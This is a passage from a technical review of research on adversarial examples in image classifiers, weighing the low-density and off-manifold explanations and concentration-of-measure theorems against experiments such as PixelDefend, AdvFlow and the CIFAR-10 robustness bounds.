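With 50,000 training images, an image that ranks above only 499 of them gets a p-value of 0.01. The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for images from the training distribution. The p-values of noisy images and of images from both gradient-sign attacks clustered near 0. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks usually make smaller changes, but the p-values of their images were also clearly uneven.

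Small p-values in this test show that perturbed images follow a different distribution from natural ones, but not that their true density is low. The p-values would be uniformly distributed for new natural images under almost any scoring function, even one that estimated density badly, provided it treated training images and new images alike. A score that only reacted to fine-grained noise would also give perturbed images small p-values. The test is also one-sided, so it cannot flag images with unusually high density, which can be just as atypical.

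### Noise is improbable too

Random noise is a bigger problem for the explanation, because it shows that low density is not sufficient for an error. Under PixelCNN, 175 of 10,000 clean test images scored above 4.5 bits per dimension, where a higher score means a less probable image. After Song and colleagues added noise of up to 8 steps, 9,874 did. The ResNet still classified 87.3% of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92.0% of the clean ones. The repeated gradient-sign attack with the same budget reduced its accuracy to 0%.

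In an appendix, Song and colleagues argue that the network's tolerance of noise comes from its inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to generalize in some ways and not others, and that the dataset doesn't guarantee it. To illustrate, they describe a classifier that copies the ResNet on images below 4.5 bits per dimension and answers at random on all others. It would get about 90.6% of clean images right, nearly as many as the original, but only 11.0% of noisy ones.

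They are right that such a classifier is possible, but the example weakens their explanation. If the same data are compatible with a classifier that handles improbable images well and with one that fails on them, the scarcity of data doesn't determine whether a classifier fails. The second premise is false as stated. It is still plausible that ordinary training leaves the classifier's answers largely unconstrained where data are scarce, which is a weaker claim. Whether the classifier makes an error there then depends on the network and on which improbable image it receives.

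The effect of a perturbation depends heavily on its direction. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) models the harmful perturbations around an image as a cap on a sphere, centred on an adversarial direction. In this model, a perturbation causes an error if enough of its length lies along that direction. If a tenth is enough, fewer than one random step in 50 million would cause an error in 3,072 dimensions. But a random step almost always lowers the density, because it has components along the thousands of directions in which photographs barely vary.

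### Raising the density again

If low density causes the errors, raising the density should remove them. PixelDefend, the defence that gave the paper its name, does this by changing each pixel value by up to 16 steps to make the image more probable under PixelCNN, and then passing the result to the unchanged classifier. Song and colleagues compared it with several other defences, among them feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colours and smooths the image without using any density model. These are the ResNet's accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 steps:

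| Perturbation | No defence | Feature squeezing | PixelDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% | 85% |
| Random noise | 87% | 82% | 83% |
| Fast gradient sign | 15% | 20% | 46% |
| Repeated fast gradient sign | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| DeepFool | 6% | 75% | 80% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 78% | 78% |

Simple smoothing recovers about as much accuracy as PixelDefend against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, so PixelDefend's results on those attacks are not evidence that density matters. The results on the two gradient-sign attacks are more informative, because smoothing barely helps against them, while PixelDefend brings accuracy to 46%.

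None of the attacks in the table took the purification step into account, and Song and colleagues had argued that attacking the combined system would be very hard. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the combined system and reduced accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%. Uesato and colleagues, working separately, reduced it to about 10%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust than adversarial training alone.

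The re-evaluation refutes the claim that PixelDefend makes a classifier robust. Song and colleagues had expected, based on the low-density explanation, that moving an image towards higher PixelCNN likelihood would restore the right answer, but the re-evaluation shows that it doesn't do so reliably. Ordinary adversarial images do still get low likelihoods from PixelCNN, as they had measured. The re-evaluation also leaves open what would happen if someone could raise the true density, because PixelCNN only approximates that density, and the purified images were still less probable than clean ones even under PixelCNN. The idea is still in use, and according to *NAPPure* (2025), most purification methods now use diffusion models to move images towards higher likelihood.

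Uesato and colleagues also tested the first premise more directly by searching for altered images that were misclassified and probable. They found images within the 8-step budget that fooled the classifier and had a higher PixelCNN likelihood than the originals. The threshold that had flagged 99.7% of ordinary adversarial images flagged none of these. Low likelihood under PixelCNN is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for an error.

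It is quite possible that these images fooled PixelCNN as well as the classifier, and that their true density is low, as the explanation requires. Pope and colleagues' attacks on Glow changed likelihoods enormously with tiny perturbations, and *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) describes likelihood networks in general as susceptible to inputs that exploit quirks of their computation. But if PixelCNN's likelihoods are too unreliable to count against the first premise, they are also weak evidence for it.

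### Errors on and off the manifold

A stronger form of the first premise replaces low density with zero density. If natural images lie on a thin surface in pixel space, usually called the data manifold, adversarial images might be points just off it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested this in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* on a dataset they had built, so they knew its manifold. Their dataset, FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. For any altered image, they could search for the closest image that these transformations can produce from the same letter and typeface.

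For ordinary adversarial examples, the closest valid image was almost always the original. The distance to the manifold was therefore nearly the full length of the perturbation, so the perturbation was almost perpendicular to the manifold. Stutz and colleagues found the same on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours.

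The result is solid, but random noise would give it too, because nearly all perturbations, harmful or not, leave the manifold at close to a right angle. A FONTS image has 784 pixels, and the transformations provide six directions along the manifold. On average, a random perturbation has 6/784 of its squared length along those directions, so over 99% points away from the manifold.

Stutz and colleagues then looked for errors on the manifold by changing an image's transformation parameters instead of its pixels. For real datasets, whose manifold is unknown, they trained a generative model for each class and changed its latent variables. They required an on-manifold adversarial example to leave the original class the most probable one under the true distribution, so a 5 that has become a 6 doesn't count. Such examples exist, but were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.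 The changes were also meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. Because they limited the change in the latent variables and not in the pixels, many of these examples are not small perturbations in the usual sense.

Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the number grew, both test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell. They concluded that on-manifold errors are simply generalization errors that an attacker has searched for. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. This fits the weaker version of the second premise, since more natural images give the network no information about what lies off the manifold. Adversarial training provides labelled examples there and reduces the errors.

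Since perturbations mostly point off the manifold anyway, the effect of that part has to be tested separately. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) split adversarial perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, approximating the manifold with an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it). In their examples from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the perpendicular part alone almost changed the classifier's answer, while the part along the manifold barely affected its scores. Attacks restricted to perpendicular directions needed only slightly larger perturbations than unrestricted attacks. Attacks restricted to the manifold needed much larger ones, which added visible features of the target class. For example, a plane's wings were shortened so that it began to look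 like a bird.

Shamir and colleagues attribute this to how a network places its decision boundary. Training penalises errors only on the training images, so the network can use the empty directions around them to separate the classes more easily. In their simulations, the boundary first moved very close to the image manifold and then formed shallow dimples around the training examples, passing just below one class and just above the other. A short step perpendicular to the manifold therefore crosses the boundary, even though the nearest natural image of the other class is far away.

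Their simulations place a flat sheet of data in three-dimensional space, which has only one direction perpendicular to the sheet, so a long enough random step would cross the boundary about half the time. CIFAR-10 has thousands of perpendicular directions, and the noise experiment shows that most of them are harmless. The model explains how errors can exist close to the manifold, but the steep directions within the perpendicular space come from the trained network, not from the absence of data.

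The manifold in these experiments is also only loosely defined. A strongly compressing autoencoder discards fine detail, so some genuine texture may count as off-manifold. Guth and colleagues' density estimates, described earlier, imply that photographs don't lie near a surface of any single dimension. The off-manifold account is still a common working assumption, though. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) assumes it, but attributes failures to transfer to the off-manifold part of a perturbation, which it argues exploits artefacts of one network. Song and colleagues had instead expected that leaving the distribution would explain why attacks do transfer.

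### A density read from the classifier itself

Lin, Mittapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Likelihood Landscapes*, looked for the link between density and robustness inside the classifier. A classifier computes a score $f_y(x)$ for each class and turns the scores into class probabilities. One can also read the scores as a joint energy model, which assigns a probability to each combination of image and label:

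$$p(x,y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad \log p(x) = \log \sum_y e^{f_y(x)} - \log Z.$$

Nobody can compute $Z$, the total over all images and labels, so the model does not give exact likelihoods. But $Z$ cancels in the ratio of two images' densities under the same classifier. If an image has scores of 5 and 1 in a two-class problem, and a perturbed copy has scores of 3 and 2, the copy's density is lower by a factor of 5.5.

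Lin and colleagues found that small random perturbations made this density drop sharply in an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. The density stayed much flatter in networks trained with adversarial training or with Jacobian regularization, which penalises a network for letting its scores change quickly with the input. Networks with stronger defences had flatter densities and higher accuracy under attack. Lin and colleagues also trained networks directly for flatness, and these were about as robust as networks trained with Jacobian regularization but less robust than adversarially trained ones.

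They suggest that adversarial examples exploit the steep drops, but their histograms compare clean images with randomly perturbed ones, not adversarial ones, and random noise rarely causes errors. The correlation also has a simpler explanation. The slope of this log-density is the average of the slopes of the class scores, weighted by the class probabilities, so when the network is confident, it is nearly the slope of the highest score. A defence that stops small perturbations from changing the scores will therefore flatten the log-density almost automatically, whether or not density has anything to do with the errors.

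There is also little reason to think the density describes images. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the class probabilities unchanged but changes $\log p(x)$ by that amount. The amount can differ from image to image, and ordinary training does not constrain it because it uses only the class probabilities. The landscapes are therefore better evidence of how steeply network outputs change with the input than of where natural images are probable.

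### Searching for errors with a flow

Dolatabadi and colleagues used a density model to find adversarial images rather than to measure the density of finished attacks. They trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10 and searched near an image's latent code, the point the flow assigns to it in a simple noise distribution. They hoped exact-likelihood models could lead to a "statistical treatment" of adversarial vulnerability. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the search fooled an ordinary classifier on 99.12% of the images it had labelled correctly, and three adversarially trained classifiers on 40.06% to 41.06%. A standard attack with full access to the classifiers' weights had success rates of 100% against the ordinary classifier and 46% to 48% against the adversarially trained ones.

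Dolatabadi and colleagues describe the resulting perturbations as lying on the image manifold. If that were right, it would count heavily against the first premise. But a flow is invertible and has as many latent values as there are pixel values, so every image has a latent code, whether it is a photograph, an ordinary adversarial example or random static. Having a code, or being a possible output of the flow, is therefore no evidence that an image is probable.

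A flow can produce the earlier two-dimensional Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, by shrinking the second latent value tenfold. A latent step of 0.3 in both directions from the centre lowers the density by only 9%, because it becomes a step of 0.03 along the narrow direction. But the earlier data-space step of 0.3 along the narrow direction, which divided the density by 90, also leads to a point with a latent code, three units from the centre. Searching near a code does favour directions in which the data vary, which may explain why the perturbations looked more like image structure than noise. Dolatabadi and colleagues compared success rates and the number of queries to the classifier, but did not report the densities needed to show that their results were probable. They also moved each result back inside the pixel budget without accounting for density.

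Having a code is more informative when the generative model has fewer hidden values than there are pixels, because most images then have no code. Athalye and colleagues used such a model, trained on MNIST, to find altered digits that the model could produce and that were close to the originals but misclassified. These digits lie on the manifold of images the model can produce, which may include digits that nobody would write.

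Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020) provide better evidence about the flow in *AdvFlow*, a longer study. They tested how well three detectors could recognise adversarial images from a similar search. They measured performance as the chance that a detector ranks an adversarial image above a non-adversarial one, so 50% is guessing. On CIFAR-10, the two best detectors reached 98% against a comparison attack that doesn't use a flow, but only 67% against AdvFlow. When the flow had random weights instead of trained ones, the same detectors reached over 99%. Training the flow on natural images therefore made its adversarial images harder to detect. AdvFlow images also had latent codes closer to those of the originals than the comparison attack's images did. On house numbers, AdvFlow's advantage was smaller, and one of the three detectors did slightly better against it than against the comparison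 attack.

Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that researchers should reconsider the assumption that adversarial images come from a different distribution than clean ones. The experiment does show that adversarial images need not be easy to detect. But 67% is still better than guessing, and a detector's failure doesn't measure density. Dolatabadi and colleagues also argue that a classifier that had learned the underlying distribution would have resisted the attack. This doesn't follow, because even an optimal classifier can have a boundary near many inputs, as in the earlier example of two overlapping normal distributions.

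### Errors without any loss of density

Artificial data with a known density allow an exact check of the first premise. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) discusses earlier work on two concentric spheres in many dimensions, one for each class, with probability spread evenly over each sphere. An attacker can move a point along its sphere until a trained classifier misclassifies it. Every point on that sphere has the same density, so the misclassified point is exactly as probable as the original.

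The 2019 paper adds a case in which the classes are thick shells and the classifier is a density model close to the true distribution. For about half of all inputs, a limited perturbation causes an error without making the input look suspicious under the model's own density. Low probability at the attacked points therefore cannot explain the vulnerability in these examples.

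## Whether high-dimensional geometry makes vulnerability inevitable

Low density can't explain the errors on the two spheres, but the geometry of high-dimensional space might explain why they are so close to correctly classified inputs. According to several theorems from 2018 that rely on this geometry, every classifier, or every imperfect one, has adversarial examples near most inputs. The theorems have different premises, and it is doubtful whether photographs meet them.

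### How a few errors can be close to everything

For a set of inputs $E$, let $\mu(E)$ be the probability that a random input falls in it, and let $E_\varepsilon$ be the set of all points within distance ε of it. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, define the concentration function as

$$h(\mu, \alpha, \varepsilon) = \inf\{\mu(E_\varepsilon) : \mu(E) \geq \alpha\}.$$

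Concentration of measure means that nearly all inputs lie within ε of any set whose probability is at least α, even when α is small and ε is short compared with the typical distance between inputs.

For a standard Gaussian, the smallest possible fraction of inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of a set with probability $\alpha$ is exactly $h = \Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) + \varepsilon)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal value is below $t$. A half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, attains this minimum. If a half-space holds 1% of the probability, half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of it, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$, and 99% lie within 4.65. For any other set with 1% of the probability, at least as many inputs lie within these distances.

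The formula does not depend on the number of dimensions $n$, but the typical length of an input grows as $\sqrt{n}$. A step of 4.65 is 8.4% of an input's typical length at CIFAR-10 size, but only 1.2% for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. The data have standard deviation 1 in every direction, so a flat boundary that cuts off 1% of them cannot be far from the rest, however long the inputs become.

To apply this to a classifier, let $E$ be the set of inputs it gets wrong. An attacker with budget ε succeeds on every input in $E_\varepsilon$, so the classifier's robust error is at least $h(\mu, \mu(E), \varepsilon)$. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) proves this bound for any distribution and any classifier. The theorem uses the error-region definition, under which an attack succeeds only if it moves the input into $E$, so a perfect classifier has no robust error. For an imperfect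 classifier, the strength of the bound depends on how concentrated the data distribution is.

### Errors on the spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied the task of telling apart points on two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. A small network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A gradient search along the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

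Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu(E))/\sqrt{n}$. In $n = 500$ dimensions, this bound is 0.10 for an error rate $\mu(E)$ of 1% and 0.23 for one error in ten million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer thus slightly more than doubles the bound. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, with training data ranging from 1,000 examples to an unlimited supply. Whenever errors were common enough to be counted, the average distance to the nearest one was close to the largest possible for that error rate, so these networks could become more robust only by making fewer errors.

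On this dataset, a classifier can avoid all errors. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so a boundary halfway between them classifies every point correctly, even after any change smaller than 0.15. One of the three designs, a network with quadratic units, learned a perfect boundary with unlimited data. With a million examples, it got most of the 500 coefficients of its boundary wrong, although its estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. Geometry explains why such rare errors are close to most points, but the errors occur because the network learned from limited data.

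### Images from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the two spheres, which don't describe photographs, with the assumption that a generative model produces the images. The model draws $d$ independent normal values and maps them to an image with a smooth function $g$. Smooth means that moving a distance $t$ in the latent space (the space of the normal values) changes the image by at most $Lt$, for some constant $L$. The latent distribution is Gaussian, so it has the concentration described above, and a smooth generator carries that concentration over to the images.

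Any classifier divides the latent space into one region per answer. If no region has more than half of the probability, the share of images whose answer an attacker can change with a perturbation of length η is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

For η = 2L, this bound is 83%. Suppose that $L = 1$ and that images are as long as their latent vectors, about $\sqrt{d}$. The perturbation is 20% of an image's length with 100 latent values, and 2% with 10,000. The theorem is about changes in prediction, so it also applies to a perfect classifier. Fawzi and colleagues also derived a version for transfer. If two classifiers disagree on at most a share δ of the images, the probability that a single perturbation changes both predictions is at least the bound for one classifier minus 2δ.

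They then estimated the limit for real datasets, using generators with 100 latent values. For CIFAR-10, the theorem guarantees that perturbations of at most 10% of an image's typical length can fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. In practice, 0.2% was enough to fool an adversarially trained network on that share. For images of house numbers, the limit was 36%, and 1.4% was enough to fool the most robust of three ordinary networks. The theorem therefore allows a CIFAR-10 classifier about 50 times as robust as the one they tested, and smoothness alone can't explain why that network was so fragile.

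Fawzi and colleagues' theorem applies to every classifier, including the human visual system. They therefore also conclude that if people resist small perturbations, no smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space can describe natural images.

### Perfect classifiers on the unit cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, make assumptions about the class densities themselves rather than about a generator. They treat an image as a point in the unit cube, with each pixel value between 0 and 1. They assume that the density of a class never exceeds some number $U$, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube has density 1. They also assume that the classifier assigns the class at most half of the cube's volume, which is true of all classes except possibly one.

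The proof takes three steps. The points that the classifier assigns to other classes fill at least half of the cube. Volume in the cube concentrates, so the points further than ε from that half have a total volume of at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}/(2\pi\varepsilon)$. The class can put at most $U$ times this much probability there. All its other images are either misclassified already or within ε of a different answer. If γ is the mean squared change per pixel value, so that $\varepsilon^2 = n\gamma$, the probability that an image of the class is misclassified or vulnerable satisfies

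$$P \geq 1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi n \gamma}}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}.$$

The published theorem has 2π in the exponent, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the proof supports only π. The argument doesn't rely on the classifier making any errors, so it holds even for perfect classifiers.

A root-mean-square change of 4/255, or four brightness steps, makes γ about 0.000246. At CIFAR-10 size, the fraction multiplying $U$ is about 1/59. At least 98% of a class spread evenly over the cube would be vulnerable, and the bound guarantees nothing only if $U$ exceeds about 59. For a 224 × 224 photograph, with $n$ = 150,528, $U$ would have to exceed about $10^{52}$.

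Densities in high dimensions easily exceed this margin, large as it looks. A class that fills a fraction $e^{-0.01n}$ of the cube has an average density of $e^{0.01n}$ there, so its peak density is at least that high. This lower bound is $2 \times 10^{13}$ at CIFAR-10 size and over $10^{653}$ for the larger photograph. Such a class doesn't have to be small in any ordinary sense, since a box that covers 99% of each pixel's range fills roughly the same fraction of the cube.

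A class spread evenly over that box is still vulnerable, though, so a void bound is not evidence of robustness. At CIFAR-10 size, shrinking the cube onto the box moves a typical point by only 0.16, while the attack has a Euclidean length of 0.87. Repeating the three steps inside the box, with the attack length reduced by 0.16, shows that over 95% of the class is misclassified or vulnerable.

The bound also limits only the total length of the perturbation, so an attacker may concentrate the change in a few pixels. It gives practically no guarantee for the usual ℓ∞ budgets, and Shafahi and colleagues note that a better proof wouldn't help much. For example, in the earlier task where the first pixel alone determines the label, an ℓ∞ attacker succeeds on the same small share of inputs in any dimension.

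If images lie on a thin surface, $U$ is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest thickening the surface with a little random noise, which makes the density finite so that the theorem applies again. However, the resulting bound is too weak to be useful in practice. With noise of up to 8 brightness steps either way, a class near a surface of few dimensions would fill roughly a fraction $(16/255)^n$ of the cube. The bound would then require a root-mean-square change of about 0.94, which is almost the difference between black and white.

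### Classes that fill very little of the space

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what a distribution must look like for a robust classifier to exist. They call a distribution concentrated if most of its mass lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with dimension. Since this is easy to confuse with concentration of measure, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a distribution localized. A class with density $q$ is localized with rate $a$ and leftover $b$ if some region $S$ satisfies

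$$q(S) \geq 1 - b \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Vol}(S) \leq C e^{-an}$$

for a constant $C$.

Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized. They scale the inputs to fit in a ball of radius 1. If a classifier has a robust error of at most δ against Euclidean changes of length ε, then for at least one class, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs must lie deeper than ε inside the region the classifier assigns to that class. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, removing a layer of thickness ε from a region in this ball leaves at most a fraction $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ of its volume, where n is the number of dimensions. The class is therefore localized with rate ε. For ε = 0.01 and n = 3,072, the fraction is about $4 \times 10^{-14}$.

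Pal and colleagues point out that localization is not sufficient, because two classes might occupy the same tiny region, and then no classifier could even be accurate. Their sufficient condition therefore also requires the classes to be separated. Each class $k$ needs a region $S_k$ that holds at least 1 − δ of its probability, and at most a share η of the class may lie within 2ε of the other classes' regions. A classifier that answers $k$ everywhere within ε of $S_k$, with some care where these zones overlap, then has a robust error of at most δ + η. The proof relies on this separation and doesn't need to assume that the regions have small volume.

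They also constructed a case on a high-dimensional sphere where the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues places no limit on robustness and a robust classifier exists. One class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point, and its density rises without limit towards that point. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. In 500 dimensions, almost all of the second class is more than 0.9 from the point, so a boundary at a distance of 0.5 from it withstands changes of up to 0.4 to almost every input. The result shows only that a robust classifier exists, and gives no general method of finding one. Finding it could still be computationally intractable, as in the task that Bubeck and colleagues constructed.

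*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises a related objection to volume arguments, which show that most points in a high-dimensional region are near its boundary. These arguments are irrelevant to natural images if the images all lie near the centre.

The theorem about the cube needs a bounded density, which localization violates, but the error-region theorem does not. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues are therefore only partly right to treat localization as violating the assumptions of concentration-based theorems in general. Localization helps only if the classifier can keep its errors out of the class. The two spheres have no volume, so the classes on them are as localized as possible, yet any classifier that misclassifies 1% of the inner sphere has errors close to nearly all of it. Squeezing a class into a smaller space can even bring its errors closer.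 If a classifier gets 1% of a Gaussian class wrong, 99% of the class is within 4.65 of an error when the standard deviation is 1, and within 0.47 when it is 0.1.

### Measuring concentration in image data

The concentration function of photographs determines how much the error-region theorem matters for them, but nobody can compute this function exactly. Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated it by searching for a set that contains a given share of the images and gains as few additional images as possible when expanded by ε. For ℓ∞ budgets, they covered the densest clusters of images with up to 75 high-dimensional boxes and took everything outside the boxes as the set. For ℓ2 budgets, they used unions of balls. With enough samples and enough boxes or balls, the estimate from the best such set provably approaches the true value.

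They compared the sets with trained networks by treating each set as the error region of an imaginary classifier:

| Data and budget | Set found: share before and after expansion | Trained network: ordinary and robust error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.35%, 8.28% | 1.20%, 10.70% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.08%, 2.12% | 1.00%, 20.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 14.22%, 29.21% | 12.70%, 52.96% |

On MNIST under ℓ∞ attack, the network was already close to the estimated limit. On CIFAR-10 its robust error was 24 points above the limit, and concentration can't account for that gap. The gap is smaller today. The leading RobustBench model of April 2026 has an ordinary error of 6.32% and a robust error of 26.29%, while another set, with 5.94% of the CIFAR-10 images, grew to 18.13% at the same budget. Concentration hardly matters for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attack. A set with 5.14% of the images grew to only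 5.83% at a budget of 0.49, which is almost exactly the usual benchmark budget.

A better search could only find sets that grow less, so apart from sampling error, the true limit may allow even more robustness than these figures suggest. But the search doesn't use labels, so it can place a hypothetical classifier's errors on whichever images are most isolated. Real classifiers tend to make errors where classes are hard to tell apart. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) argues that a limit computed without labels is not meaningful for this reason. The measurements show that concentration doesn't force high vulnerability on CIFAR-10, but they leave open whether anyone could learn a classifier whose errors fall on such isolated images.

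Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, estimated the limit from generators instead of samples. They used a separate generator for each class, because a single smooth generator has to pass continuously from one class to another and stretches the latent space more. If generator $i$ stretches latent steps by at most a factor $L_i$, a classifier with ordinary error $r_i$ on that class has a robust error of at least about

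$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(r_i) + \frac{\varepsilon}{L_i}\right).$$

If the ordinary error is 15%, the factor is 15 and the ℓ2 budget is 2, the theorem implies a robust error of at least 18%, only three percentage points above the ordinary error.

To estimate the factors, they sampled 1,000 latent points per class, tried 2,000 neighbours of each and recorded the largest stretch. The estimates for handwritten digits were mostly around 8 to 10. A single generator for all digits had a factor of 27, at which the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues gave no limit for budgets below 3.

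Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers on images from the same generators, so that they could compare the classifiers' accuracy with the limit for the same distribution. On pictures of ten ImageNet classes, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, the best adversarially trained classifier had 49.1% robust accuracy at a budget of 2, and the limit was 81.8%. At a budget of 3, the figures were 27.8% and 80.0%. On generated digits at a budget of 3, they were 58.9% and 97.2%.

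Sampling can miss the largest stretch, so the true factors may be higher, but that would only raise the limit and widen the gap. A more serious worry is that the theorem's limit may be far above what any classifier can achieve. To check, Zhang and colleagues attacked the classifiers using only images that the generators can produce. Robust accuracy was much higher than under the unrestricted attack, and close to the limit. They prove that the best achievable robust accuracy lies between this value and the limit, because a hypothetical classifier could copy the trained one on generated images and be correct everywhere else. This argument relies on the error-region definition, and nobody knows how to train such a classifier. The restricted attack is also hard to optimise, so it may have missed errors.

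### The same images at higher resolution

Concentration arguments predict that adversarial vulnerability grows with dimension, but CIFAR-10 and MNIST images are small. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the prediction by shrinking large images to several sizes, which changes the dimension but not the subject matter. Their datasets were VegSeed (4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes), Food-30 (15,000 photographs of 30 dishes) and ResynthDB (17,411 AI-generated pictures, where the task is to identify which of ten generators made each one).

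They first measured localization. For each class, they fitted a box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most and least, and computed $\lambda = -\ln(\text{volume})/n$. A value of 0.8 means that the sides of the box average 0.45 of a pixel's range, and 2.9 means that they average 0.055. These are the mean values over classes:

| Dataset | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
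|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

The classes thus become more localized as resolution rises. With densities this high, the cube theorem guarantees nothing unless $\pi\gamma$ exceeds roughly λ. Even at λ = 0.8, that requires changing pixels by about half their range. Real attacks in this study typically needed a γ between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$.

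Part of the rise in λ is probably an artefact. A box in $n$ dimensions has zero volume unless there are more than $n$ images, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. At 96 × 96 there are 27,648 dimensions, nearly as many as images, and the narrowest directions of such a sample look narrower than they are. For independent Gaussian data, this would inflate λ by about 0.4 at 96 × 96 and 0.03 at 32 × 32. Copies of a few hundred photographs are far from independent, so the inflation could be larger. But even at the lowest resolution, λ is so far above πγ that the cube theorem is void for these images with or without this inflation.

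They then trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, four resolutions and four treatments: no defence, JPEG compression of the input, denoising, and adversarial training. For each network, they found the smallest change that fooled it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. These are the results for the most robust network at each size, converted to root-mean-square brightness steps:

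| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Adversarial examples became easier to make with each increase in image size, even though the theorem meant to explain this no longer applied. The mean squared change needed to create one fell about 6-fold for Food-30, 15-fold for VegSeed and over 20-fold for ResynthDB. The networks for larger images usually had higher accuracy without an attack, so they could still be more accurate under very small ones.

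Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues proved that, on the cube, an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer needs only a slightly larger perturbation than one who accepts any wrong answer, if class densities stay bounded and the target class has at least a fixed fraction $V_0$ of the volume. An additional Euclidean length of about $\sqrt{\ln(1/V_0)/\pi}$ is enough. For a class that fills a thousandth of the cube, this is 1.5 in any dimension, which becomes negligible per pixel as images grow. However, their measurements are evidence against the bounded densities that the proof assumes. In the experiments, reaching a chosen wrong answer required on average 2 to 4 times the mean squared change needed to reach an arbitrary one. This ratio fell as resolution increased for VegSeed and Food-30, but for ResynthDB it ended higher than it started, at 3.9.

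Whether the growing vulnerability counts as a law of geometry depends partly on how one measures it. Going from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 images multiplies the number of pixel values by 39. If a perturbation of fixed Euclidean length were always enough to fool the classifier, as it is for classes that fill the cube, the mean squared change would fall 39-fold. It fell by less on all three datasets, so the perturbations grew in Euclidean length, for example from 2.0 to 5.2 on Food-30.

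Shafahi and colleagues had studied the opposite extreme, where extra pixels add no information. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, and proved that the best achievable robustness, measured per pixel, stays the same. (For some simple distributions, the optimal classifier is also equally robust whatever the number of dimensions.) But conventionally trained networks became much more fragile on the enlarged digits, while adversarially trained ones stayed about as robust, consistent with the theorem. CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable than networks for 56 × 56 digits, although the images have almost the same number of dimensions, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 images.

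Half of their proof also applies to the newer experiment. A classifier for 256 × 256 images could average each block of 4 × 4 pixels and pass the result to a network trained at 64 × 64. Averaging can't increase the root-mean-square size of a perturbation. On VegSeed, an attacker would therefore need about 6.6 brightness steps, three times the 2.2 that fooled the best network trained at the larger size. The figure is approximate because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank their images by interpolation rather than block averaging. Networks trained on the smaller images were also somewhat less accurate on unperturbed images.

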